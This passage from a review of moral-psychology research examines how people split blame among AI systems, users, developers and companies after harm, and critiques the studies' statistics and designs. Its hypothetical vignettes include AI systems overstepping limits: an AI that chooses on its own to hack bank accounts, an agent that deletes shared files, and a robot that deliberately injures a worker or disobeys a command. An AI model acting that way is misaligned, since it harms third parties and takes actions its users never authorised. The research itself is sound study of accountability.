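Even the fall in the company's share is weak evidence. Joo used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and so halve the p-value. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.085 for the AI's larger share and 0.089 for the company's smaller one. A one-tailed test is especially hard to justify for the company, because Joo had predicted that someone would get less blame but not who, and with four human parties there were four chances of finding a drop.

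### Why a fixed total forces a trade-off

Suppose the employee gives the wholesaler 60 points of blame for the lost records, the developer 30 and the agent 10, on a scale with no upper limit. The employee then learns that the agent had noticed there was no backup, and raises the agent's blame to 40, but does not lower the blame given to the wholesaler or the developer.

If a researcher asks for percentages, however, the employee has to express 60, 30 and 40 as shares of 130. The wholesaler's share falls from 60 to 46 per cent and the developer's from 30 to 23, while the agent's rises from 10 to 31. A researcher who saw only the percentages would conclude that 14 points of blame had shifted from the wholesaler to the agent.

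Joo's separate ratings show the same thing on a small scale. If we count a rating of 1 as no fault and convert the average ratings into shares of the total, the company's share falls from 31.3 to 30.7 per cent when the AI is humanlike, even though participants rated the company's fault higher.

Because the shares of blame add up to a fixed total, an increase in one party's share must reduce the others' combined share, but it doesn't determine how that loss is divided among them. In the experiment with the violent videos, the AI's share rose by 4.4 points, so the other parties together lost 4.4. If they had all lost in proportion to their original shares, the company would have lost about 1.4 points. It lost 6.3, while the programmer gained 2.8. Participants may have excused the company in particular, or the sample may have been too small to estimate the shares accurately.

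Separate ratings can mislead too. Participants rated the company and the programmer at around 6 out of 7. Someone who thinks the company deserves far more blame than the scale allows could come to blame it less and still answer 7, which would hide a real shift in blame. Joo also suggests that people find it harder to distinguish the parties' roles when they don't have to weigh them against each other.

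Percentages of blame are useful for deciding how to split a bill for damages, but separate ratings of each party are better for finding out whether people still think the company did wrong. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on punishing AI, lists whether blame is zero-sum as one of the field's open questions.

### "Autonomous robot" or "machine"

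*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) used a much subtler manipulation than Joo's. In the first two experiments, each participant read eight accounts of accidents in workplaces and other settings. In one, a metal rod on a production line impaled a car-plant worker in the shoulder. Four of the accounts described the equipment involved as an "autonomous robot" and four as a "machine". The two versions of each account differed only in this label.

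In the first experiment, with 145 participants, the robot label raised agency ratings by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29 points on seven-point scales. In the second, with 143 participants, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35. Participants attributed almost no experience to robots or machines, and the two averages differed by 0.01 points, so experience can't explain the extra blame. These effects are small, but the researchers changed only a word or two.

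The first experiment also asked about a manager responsible for employees' health and safety. Participants blamed the manager about equally whether a robot or a machine was involved (a difference of 0.03 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15). If the robot label took any blame off the manager, it was probably less than a tenth of a point. This is the most precise evidence that people can blame a machine more without blaming a human less. However, the researchers had told participants that the manager was "directly responsible" for safety, which gave them little reason to excuse the manager.

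Dawtry and Callan argue that participants blamed robots more because they saw more agency in them, and support this with a mediation analysis. But they assigned only the label, so the analysis can't establish the causal order. They say they did not test whether people attribute more agency to robots because they blame them more. They consider this unlikely because people would have no reason to blame a robot more for identical harm unless they already saw something blameworthy in it.

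That argument is reasonable, but something other than a mind could make the robot seem blameworthy. The word "autonomous" also suggests that nobody was operating the robot, which makes it a more obvious cause of the accident. One of the three questions in the blame score was whether the robot or machine had caused the accident.

The third experiment dealt better with the possibility that blame affects perceived agency, rather than the other way around. Its 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot with either more or less sophisticated abilities and rated its agency. They then read that the robot had fired its machine gun during a raid, in circumstances that were not fully clear, and that a girl had died of her wounds. Because participants rated the robot's agency before they knew of any harm, a wish to blame it for her death couldn't have affected those ratings.

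Participants rated the sophisticated robot higher on agency than the unsophisticated one (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 against 2.95). They blamed the commanding officer almost equally in the two versions (5.02 and 5.03). They blamed the robot's operator slightly less when the robot was sophisticated (4.73 against 4.90). That difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of up to about half a point. The descriptions also differed in how much human oversight the robot had, so the experiment tested the combined effect of capability and independence rather than the effect of mind attribution alone.

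### How much does a robot have to understand?

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), tested how sophisticated a robot must be before people blame it. They gave 347 participants the potato farm scenario from their groundwater study, in which the robot Jarvis spreads a new fertiliser. This time, Jarvis knows there is a 20 per cent chance of polluting the groundwater.

The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version has those concepts, can hold a conversation and has a theory of mind, meaning that it forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most advanced version also has something like emotions. For instance, it learns to associate distress with a low battery.

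Participants rated how far Jarvis knew that it was putting people's health at risk, which the researchers treat as a measure of recklessness. They gave the simplest robot much lower ratings than the others and blamed it much less. The robot's sophistication explained about 35 per cent of the variation in the knowledge ratings and 13 per cent in blame. Giving the robot emotions made no reliable difference, consistent with Dawtry and Callan's finding that people can blame robots that don't seem to feel anything.

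Participants thought all three robots had acted about equally wrongly, so what Jarvis understood affected whether they blamed it but not whether they thought it had done something wrong. The path model of blame predicts this, because people can notice that an act broke a norm before they consider the mind behind it. Blame for Jarvis didn't depend significantly on whether anyone fell ill, so the study did not replicate the inverse outcome effect that Stuart and Kneer had reported.

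The researchers conclude that people shift blame from the company to the robot as the robot gets more sophisticated. The drop in blame for the company was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but participants judged the company significantly less reckless and its decision less wrong when the robot was more advanced.

A simpler account could also explain these results. The questions were about the company's decision to have Jarvis manage the fields, and giving that job to a robot with no concept of human health is a worse decision than giving it to one that understands the danger. Participants therefore had reason to criticise the company less when it used the more advanced robot, whether or not they blamed the robot. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a version in which the company has no way of knowing how sophisticated its robot is. If people still blamed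 the company less when the robot was advanced, that would be much stronger evidence that blame shifts from the company to the robot.

### Blame for the people behind the system

The evidence from real incidents is less clear. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven such incidents, including a beauty contest whose AI judge the media called "racist" after it chose mostly light-skinned winners. When an incident ended in a moral violation, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but they did not judge the conduct of the organisation, the programmer or the users more wrong.

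Participants did not judge people's conduct any less wrong after a violation, so this does not appear to be scapegoating. They may have thought that the programmer's work was just as good or bad whatever the AI went on to do. Also, only 43.5 per cent of those who read about a violation were certain that there had been one. Participants who saw more mind in the AI judged its conduct more wrong and more intentional. But Shank and DeSanti measured how much mind participants saw in the AI rather than controlling it. Telling participants about the algorithm raised mind attribution only marginally, so the study can't show that seeing a mind made the AI's conduct seem worse.

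Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether a factory robot injured a worker by accident or on purpose. The robot either malfunctions or learns that it can work faster without her. The worker dies in the first experiment (276 participants) and cuts her finger in the second (186 participants).

Participants blamed the robot more when it acted intentionally, but they did not blame the company or the developers less. When Lucy died, they blamed the company and the developers about as much when the robot meant to kill her as when it did not. When she cut her finger, they blamed both more if the robot had done it intentionally. This makes sense, because the developers built a robot that attacks its coworkers and the company put it to work. In both experiments, participants blamed the developers most, then the company, then the robot.

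Intentional harm also raised ratings of the robot's agency and experience, but in the mediation analysis only experience helped to explain why participants blamed the intentional robot more. Dawtry and Callan, by contrast, found that agency mattered and experience didn't. In Joo's correlational study, both predicted the AI's share of responsibility, experience more strongly.

The findings probably disagree partly because the studies asked different questions. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba measured agency by asking about memory, recognition, reasoning and communication, and every participant had already read that the robot could learn and recognise faces. Their experience questions covered consciousness, anger and personality. Someone who reads that a robot killed a colleague to speed up its work could easily think the robot capable of anger. Dawtry and Callan's agency questions included self-control,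 which is closer to what people need to know before they blame someone.

Only the intentional version of the fatal story mentioned that it was unclear whether the robot felt remorse, which suggests to readers that it might have. Experience ratings still rose in the version with the cut finger, which had no such line, so the line can't be the whole explanation. The researchers measured mind attribution but did not manipulate it, and they acknowledge that the relationship could run in reverse.

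### When the cause is unclear

In most of these stories, participants could tell what the machine had done. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, by Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), examined a case where the cause was harder to identify. Forty-eight people in Japan played ten rounds of a game for money against a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each round, both players chose either to ask for more money or to leave it to the other, and the two choices together determined what each player won. The partner's choices came in a random order, regardless of what the participant did.

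Kawai and colleagues told participants that earlier players had earned an average of 500 yen, a false figure that no participant reached. They then asked how much the participant and the partner had each caused the shortfall, and how responsible each was for it. Participants who attributed more agency to the robot were less inclined to see it as the cause, while those who attributed more experience to it held it more responsible. The researchers found neither relationship for the computer.

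So a reputation for intelligence might protect a system from blame when nobody knows what went wrong. If the wholesaler's server had kept no log, colleagues who thought highly of the agent might suspect that the employee had typed a careless instruction. If the log showed that the agent had deleted the folder, that opinion could make them blame it more, because they would expect it to know better.

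The evidence for this is tentative. Kawai and colleagues measured mind attribution rather than manipulating it, so participants who thought the robot had ruined the game may have decided for that reason that it wasn't very clever. They also subtracted each participant's rating of their own part from their rating of the robot's part, so participants who blamed themselves more would appear to blame the robot less, even if their opinion of the robot hadn't changed. Joo's fixed total creates a similar problem.

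### Wanting to punish a system that isn't aware

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found that many people blame an AI system even when they see no mind in it. We wouldn't expect this if people blamed AI systems because they saw minds in them. The study recruited 3,315 people in the United States, plus a demographically representative sample of 244 that gave similar results. It used stories about harm in medicine or war caused by a supervised or completely autonomous AI program, robot or human.

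Participants rated responsibility, punishment and awareness on four-point scales. The averages below imply that the scales ran from 0 to 3.

| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

If every answer was a whole number from 0 to 3, at least a fifth of the people who judged a machine wanted to punish it even though they thought it had no awareness at all. The averages alone can't show this overlap, but the published standard deviations imply that at least 57 per cent wanted some punishment and at most 37 per cent saw any awareness in the machine.

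Participants also doubted that punishment would achieve much. Before reading the story, they had rated several statements on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they disagreed that punishing the machine would serve as retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine couldn't pay compensation. Reform was the only purpose they accepted (0.55), since they thought a machine could learn from its mistakes.

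Participants do not seem to have understood "punish" to mean something like retraining. If they had, those who believed most in reform should have wanted the most punishment, but the correlation was −0.02. The wish to punish correlated more strongly with the belief that punishment would deter the machine (0.34) or serve as retribution (0.28), although most participants doubted that punishment would work.

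Participants also held the people and companies connected with the machine responsible and wanted to punish them, so a shortage of human culprits doesn't explain the result either. When the machine was completely autonomous rather than supervised, participants held it more responsible and its supervisor less responsible. But they also held the other parties, such as the manufacturer, more responsible, so although some blame may have moved away from the supervisor, it didn't all go to the machine.

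Ungless and colleagues suggest that punishing a machine can be worthwhile to people even if the machine can't suffer or learn from it, because punishment expresses condemnation and shows others what behaviour is unacceptable. They describe a 2004 experiment in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants were willing to give up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. A person who does this may be expressing anger without believing that the computer has a mind.

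The review also points out that so little has been measured that researchers don't know whether the public would see deleting a system as a punishment, or whether punishing a developer instead would satisfy the victims. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response to harm by AI falls short of what people expect.

Researchers often measure blame and punishment together, although they aren't the same. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's blame score, for example, included a question about whether the robot should be punished. Some of the blame they report could therefore come from people calling for punishment to express their reaction to the harm, which might not depend on seeing a mind in the robot.

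Their third experiment also suggests that people can blame a system more without clearly attributing more mind to it. The robot ignores Lucy's command and costs the company a fifth of its quarterly profit. The 151 participants blamed the robot more if it had disobeyed intentionally than if it had malfunctioned, but their ratings of its agency and experience did not differ significantly. They did see the disobedience as more intentional, so believing that the robot meant to disobey on this occasion may have been enough to increase blame.

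Joo's correlational study suggests the same. Extrapolating its trend implies that participants who saw no mind in the AI would assign it about 3 per cent of the responsibility, compared with an average of 8 per cent. The lowest share they could assign was 1 per cent. So people who see no mind in a system may still blame it, but only a little.

Lima and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with Malle and colleagues' path model, in which people blame only an agent that they think can understand norms. But awareness is just one part of mind. A participant could deny that a military robot is aware of its actions and still think that it plans, chooses targets and could have decided not to fire. Researchers could ask about each of these abilities to find out whether people who want to punish a machine they consider unaware think it has any other mental capacity.

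The finding also counts against motivated blame. If the wish to punish led people to see whatever mind they needed to justify it, participants who wanted to punish a machine should have decided that it knew what it was doing. Many of them didn't, and were apparently content to punish it anyway. The study can't rule out that they attributed slightly more awareness to the machine than they would have if it had done nothing wrong, because every machine in the study caused harm.

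## When do developers and users escape blame, and when do they attract it?

When an AI system causes harm, whether a user or developer escapes blame depends less on whether people see a mind in the system than on who chose the harmful act, what observers know about each person's conduct, and whether the person assigning the blame is also a suspect.

### Who decided to hack the bank?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people judge a user and an AI system that both contribute to a crime. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a man, Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". In the story, the AI considered various options and decided to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants then rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

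Participants rated the AI higher than Henry on causing the losses (80.4 against 42.2), on blame (78.4 against 45.0) and on being able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). Henry's request was harmless and the story mentioned no other person who might be at fault, so participants weren't blaming the AI in place of someone who clearly deserved it, even though the result looks like scapegoating.

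Carro and Lagnado then varied who made the decisions. In one version, Henry tells the AI to break into accounts at the bank. In another, he only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself to pursue power and then money. In a further experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The table gives the average blame in each version, including two with a negligent developer.

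| What happened | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for the hack, AI carries it out | 86.8 | 47.5 | Not mentioned |
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.8 | Not mentioned |
| Henry mentions his plans, AI chooses goal and hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not mentioned |
| AI asks for the hack, Henry carries it out | 87.1 | 57.3 | Not mentioned |
| AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | Not mentioned |
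| Henry asks for the hack, developer ignored test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Henry got far more blame when he requested the hack than when he requested money, and the AI got less, although it broke into the accounts in both cases. Whether the AI chose the goal as well as the method made no difference. Henry still got about 49 points of blame when he had only talked about his plans. Participants disagreed a lot (the standard deviation was about 35 points), and some may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure, but many were evidently reluctant to clear Henry completely.

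The AI also got less blame than Henry for doing the same thing. The gap was about 20 points when they chose to hack the bank after a vague request, and about 40 when they did it on explicit instructions. Following orders seems to be a much better excuse for an AI than for a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people think a human is freer to refuse, though they didn't measure perceived control. Separately recruited groups judged the AI and Henry, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

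Participants also thought the AI could foresee the losses better when it chose to hack after Henry's vague request than when he ordered the hack (68.9 against 51.5). A wish to blame the AI could have raised this rating. The story could also have raised it, because it describes the AI analysing its options only in the version where the AI makes the choice.

A vague instruction can therefore protect a user from blame, and it may also make wrongdoing more tempting. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people who delegated a task to a machine cheated more when they gave it a goal than when they gave it rules. Over 80 per cent of those who set a goal cheated. Henry, however, was designed to be innocent. If observers suspected that a user had kept an instruction vague on purpose, they might blame that user almost as much as they would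 blame someone who had asked for the hack outright.

### A developer who didn't test enough

In the two versions with a developer, an investigation finds that the developer behaved badly. In the version where Henry asks for the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Henry asks only for money, the developer had failed to test the system properly.

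Participants blamed the developer heavily in both cases. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, they blamed the developer more than the AI. (The paper's discussion at one point calls the AI more blameworthy, but its tables give the developer the higher score.)

Participants blamed the developer that had run the tests and the one that had not about equally, even though they thought the first was much better able to foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7). The path model of blame allows for this, since the second developer evidently had a duty to look for the danger and neglected it. The result is harder to explain if people adjust their beliefs about foresight to support their blame, because they should then have thought the two developers about equally able to foresee the harm.

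The developer's negligence also reduced Henry's blame when his request was vague. It fell from 49.7 to 36.4, even though this version of the story added that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Blame for the AI fell from 73.8 to 68.5, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because they found no significant difference between the two falls, and the published figures are compatible with a drop of up to about 15 points for the AI. When Henry had asked for the hack, the developer's negligence didn't reduce his blame at all.

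Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against a responsibility gap, the idea that autonomous systems can cause harm for which no human is responsible. The results suggest that people are willing to blame a developer for what an autonomous system chose to do, but both developers in the experiments had behaved badly. The experiments didn't include the harder case of a developer that tested the system carefully and still missed the danger.

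In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the language model 69.9 points of blame and the tool 79.3. When Henry had made a vague request, they gave him 28.2 points, compared with 49.7 when the AI was a single system. His request was the same in both cases, so describing the AI as two parts seems to have reduced his blame. The description made no difference to his blame when he had asked for the hack.

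### "Dr. A.I. made an error"

Companies often describe their products as if they were people, for instance saying that a chatbot can "understand" computer code. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tests whether such wording changes whom people hold responsible. The 122 participants, all from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina, read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people were hospitalized and one died.

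In the version that presented the chatbot as an agent, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew" about users, but "made an error" when it recommended the cure. In the version that presented it as an instrument, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give good advice, and the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

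| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The wording barely changed the averages. The researchers caution that averages summarize these data poorly because the answers clustered at points such as 0, 50 and 100. Using a statistical model better suited to such ratings, they found that the agent wording led participants with little AI experience, but not more experienced ones, to assign more responsibility to the AI.

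The researchers believe the wording works by leading people to anthropomorphize the system. People familiar with AI already have some idea of how it works, so they have less need to imagine it as a person. But participants' general tendency to anthropomorphize, measured with a questionnaire, didn't help predict their answers.

The researchers report that the agent wording also led participants, especially experienced ones, to hold the company less responsible. They warn that such language "can cause even experienced individuals to fail to hold AI companies accountable". The evidence for this is weak. On average, participants held the company slightly more responsible when they read the agent wording. The statistical model's estimates for wording and for its interaction with experience also have opposite signs. This would normally mean that the effect of the wording shrinks or reverses as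 experience increases, but the researchers report that it grows.

The two versions also differed in more than grammar, since only the agent version called the recommendation an error and the instrument version mentioned the company more often. So the experiment provides some evidence that agent wording makes inexperienced people hold an AI more responsible, but little that it protects the company from blame. Joo's humanlike descriptions didn't clearly protect the company either.

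People may hold a system partly responsible just because it is called AI. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared two kinds of warning system for cars. People divided responsibility between the driver and the system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they considered both systems mere tools.

### Harmful creations and their makers

Harm can also strengthen the link between a creation and its maker. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents: Bad Is More Owned Than Good* (2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 2,499 participants. In six of them, a biologist called Eliza builds a living creature, Krugon, from the organs of dead people. In most versions, Krugon gets out of the laboratory and either drowns a dog or saves one from drowning.

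Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owned Krugon when it did harm than when it did good, and they thought she deserved blame for the harm. The researchers suggest that people sometimes call someone an owner to mark that person as responsible. In one experiment, participants could say that Eliza deserved blame but didn't own Krugon. They still preferred to say that she owned it and deserved blame, so they weren't calling her the owner only because they had no other way to criticise her.

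Motivated blame could explain this too, if people who want to blame Eliza exaggerate her connection to Krugon. In an experiment with 370 participants, the organs came either from a morgue or from people whose history carried moral weight, such as prison inmates when Krugon did harm. Using prisoners' organs did not strengthen the effect, as it might have if a wish to blame Eliza were behind it. Nor did participants think she had more control over Krugon after it drowned the dog, as they should have if they wanted to blame her.

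In another experiment, with 402 participants, Eliza either hoped Krugon would be violent and made it with organs from murderers and robbers, or hoped it would be peaceful and used donated organs. After Krugon drowned the dog, participants were no more likely to think Eliza owned Krugon if she had wanted it to be violent, even though someone who creates a violent creature on purpose deserves more blame than someone whose creature turns violent unexpectedly.

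These results count against motivated blame, but they aren't decisive. The researchers acknowledge that building a creature from corpses may seem so reckless that participants wanted to blame Eliza whatever organs she used. In that case, the origin of the organs wouldn't have changed their wish to blame her, and the researchers didn't measure that wish separately. In the experiment on Eliza's hopes, when she had hoped for a peaceful creature, participants agreed that she owned it about equally whether it did harm or good, which the researchers' own explanation doesn't predict. None of the experiments included a neutral outcome, so good deeds may have reduced perceived ownership rather than harm increasing it.

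The tests also concerned Eliza's ownership and control, not Krugon's mind. In another experiment, participants saw harmful creations as more strongly owned even when they were moulds or vines, so the effect doesn't depend on the creation having a mind.

It is unclear whether harm makes people more likely to think an AI system has an owner. One supplementary experiment found no such effect for robots, and another had mixed results. People may already assume that manufactured objects have owners, which would leave little room for harm to strengthen that belief. The researchers expect the effect only when ownership is in doubt, and a company's ownership of its commercial chatbot is usually clear.

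*The Double Standard of Ownership* provides more direct evidence that owners attract blame. In its three experiments, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner. But they always judged the two together, and the paper suggests that people might blame the property more if it were the only one they could blame.

### Sharing a job with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that working with an AI can make a person seem more responsible for a mistake. Its four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, described a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but it isn't clear which of them was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide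 the responsibility between the employee and the teammate.

The employee's share was 7 to 13 points out of 100 higher when the teammate was an AI, whether the mistake was serious or just a filing error. This was also true when participants imagined being the employee themselves, although nothing in the story suggested that the employee had done anything wrong.

The researchers tested whether perceived mind could explain the difference. In an experiment, 601 participants rated how well the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. As expected, they saw less mind in the AI than in the human colleague (about 3.6 against 4.8 out of 7). But once the researchers controlled for whether the teammate was an AI or a human, the mind ratings didn't reliably predict how much responsibility participants gave the employee. If anything, the employee's share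 rose by about one point for each extra point of mind in the teammate, whereas it should have fallen if seeing more mind in the teammate shifted blame away from the employee.

In Joo's study, the AI's share of responsibility did rise with perceived mind, but the people and organisations sharing it weren't the AI's teammates.

Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the important factor is autonomy, meaning how much freedom the AI seems to have within its role. An AI could seem intelligent but have little freedom because the bank restricts what it may do. In a different experiment, with 602 participants, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI teammate raised the employee's share.

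However, the comparison between autonomy and mind was unfair. Participants used sliders to divide both autonomy and responsibility between the two teammates, but they rated the teammate's mind on its own, using an ordinary scale. Answers given in the same format tend to correlate more strongly, which would favour autonomy. The researchers also didn't preregister the experiments, and neither mediation analysis can establish a causal order.

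The slider has the same drawback as Joo's percentages, since the employee's share may go up only because people think an AI can bear less responsibility than a colleague. This is plausible because the AI got less blame than a human in every role in Carro and Lagnado's separate ratings. Under either explanation, though, the employee gets a larger share of the reprimand, and in some real accidents the nearest human operator has also taken much of the blame.

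In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. One difference from the bank scenarios is that these decision-makers had handed over the decision, while the bank employee still took part in it.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* supports the idea that people hold a human less responsible for a decision when more of it is handed to an AI. Its 300 participants read about a legal decision in which the AI's involvement was low, moderate or high. As involvement rose from low to high, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Participants rated the two separately, so rating the AI higher didn't require rating the human lower. But the human also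 had less authority when the AI was more involved, which is a good reason to hold that person less responsible.

### When a human and a machine both contribute to an accident

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases where a human and a machine independently contributed to harm, in settings such as driving, medicine and military operations. Across three studies with 628 participants, people gave more blame to the one that had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

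In the third study, blaming one driver also reduced blame for the other. This is clearer evidence than Joo's that a machine's fault can reduce a person's blame, although the effect was equally strong in the other direction. In Dawtry and Callan's accidents, by contrast, calling a machine a robot increased its blame without measurably reducing the safety manager's. This may be because two drivers in a crash are rival explanations for the same event, so evidence against one helps clear the other. A manager has a separate duty to keep workers safe, which a robot's mistake doesn't remove.

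According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people in an earlier study judged accidents in which a driver and a semi-autonomous car both made mistakes, and they blamed the driver more than the car. People may expect the driver to correct the car's mistakes because the two share control, whereas they wouldn't expect this of someone acting independently of the machine.

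### Blaming an AI for one's own mistakes

Participants in most of these experiments had no reason to prefer one culprit to another. But after a real incident, the people with the strongest views about who is at fault may be those who would otherwise be blamed.

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,259 participants. In the first, 391 people imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. They all read one story in which the owner selects an "Assertive" driving mode and the car hits a pedestrian, and another in which the owner selects a "Chill" mode and the car stops in time.

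Participants judged themselves slightly more leniently than Alex for the accident (−32.6 against −36.0 on a scale from −50 to 50). They also attributed more agency to the car when it was theirs (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7), a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. This is unusually direct evidence that a motive can affect how much mind people see in an AI system, because only the car's owner changed.

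The motive, however, was to protect oneself, which differs from being angry and wanting a culprit. The result also has other possible explanations. People may think more highly of a car they imagine owning. Participants rated agency only once, after reading both stories, so the higher rating may have had little to do with the accident. One question was also how well the car could "feel what is happening around it", which is closer to having good sensors than to planning or self-control.

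In the second experiment, 587 participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley split $10 with a stranger after consulting an AI adviser called Delphi. When Delphi had called it ethical to keep $8, participants judged themselves more leniently than Riley for doing so (−11.6 against −20.8). When Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 against −12.9). In the third experiment, the 281 participants were more lenient towards someone of their own gender when Delphi had approved the selfish choice, but not when the person had decided without an AI.

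Dong and Bocian conclude that people shift responsibility to an AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. This interpretation is reasonable, but they never asked participants how responsible the AI was. They also didn't include a human adviser for comparison, so the results don't show that an AI makes a better excuse than a person.

Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest that people favour themselves to a similar extent whether they work with an AI or a human. When the bank employee worked with an AI, participants gave themselves about 8 points less responsibility than they gave an employee called Jo. When the teammate was human, the difference was about 10 points. An employee may therefore play down their own part in a mistake and still accept more responsibility than they would if they had worked with a human colleague.

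There is some evidence of the same bias outside imagined scenarios. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students with open access to ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for errors. The bias was smaller when the researchers asked students to reflect on their own thinking.

### When is scapegoating likely?

Scapegoating is most likely when people know what the system did but not what the people around it did. Suppose the wholesaler publishes the AI agent's log on the day it loses the customer records, but nobody outside the company learns for months that there was no backup. Until then, the public knows only about a harmless request and an agent that chose to delete a folder. This is close to the story in which Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI most of the blame, but unlike Henry's story, it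 leaves out someone who was at fault.

The risk is greater if the account comes from someone with a reason to blame the agent. The employee who typed the request might blame it to protect their job, and the wholesaler might blame it to keep its customers. Humanlike descriptions of the agent probably lead people to blame it more, particularly people who know little about AI, but the evidence that such descriptions reduce blame for companies is much weaker.

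People attract blame when it emerges that they asked for the harm, ignored a warning or neglected a duty. Carro and Lagnado's experiments provide the strongest evidence. Participants gave over 75 points of blame to a user who had requested the hack and to both negligent developers, even though the AI had carried out the hack. People are also likely to get more of the blame if they kept the final say or if the system had little freedom to act differently.

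But blame can return to the wrong person. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants held an employee who worked with an AI more responsible, even though they had no evidence that the employee had made the mistake. At the wholesaler, the employee's name is in the log next to the request, but the manager who never arranged a backup doesn't appear in it.

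## What happens when juries, courts and legislators assign fault for AI harm?

Under current American law, an AI system can't be a defendant, bear fault or pay compensation. Jurors may still think that the wholesaler's agent deserves, say, 20 per cent of the blame for the lost records. They have to assign that share to a person or a company. If they assign it to the victim, the victim receives less money.

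### A mock trial in three phases

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where jurors shift blame that they can't assign to a machine. The 199 participants were U.S. residents with at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted as fault only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen that kind of harm.

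Each participant then judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed an AI system called GenAIZ, and the person who used it. Neither the user nor the company meant to cause the loss. One of the stories, about data loss, is similar to that of the wholesaler's agent.

| Story | What goes wrong | Verdicts that gave the AI some fault |
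|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings. A scammer uses one to get money from her husband. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man gives a friend GenAIZ's diet plan and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition and ignores GenAIZ's warning to see a doctor. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel. Z Inc. trains GenAIZ on it, and GenAIZ reproduces long excerpts for strangers. | 39.6% |
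| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website. It deletes files on a shared server, mostly from a neighbour's shop that had no backup. | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then read that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault. In the second phase, they divided the fault again among the other three. Before the third phase, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and they could then change their verdict.

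### How many participants blamed the AI?

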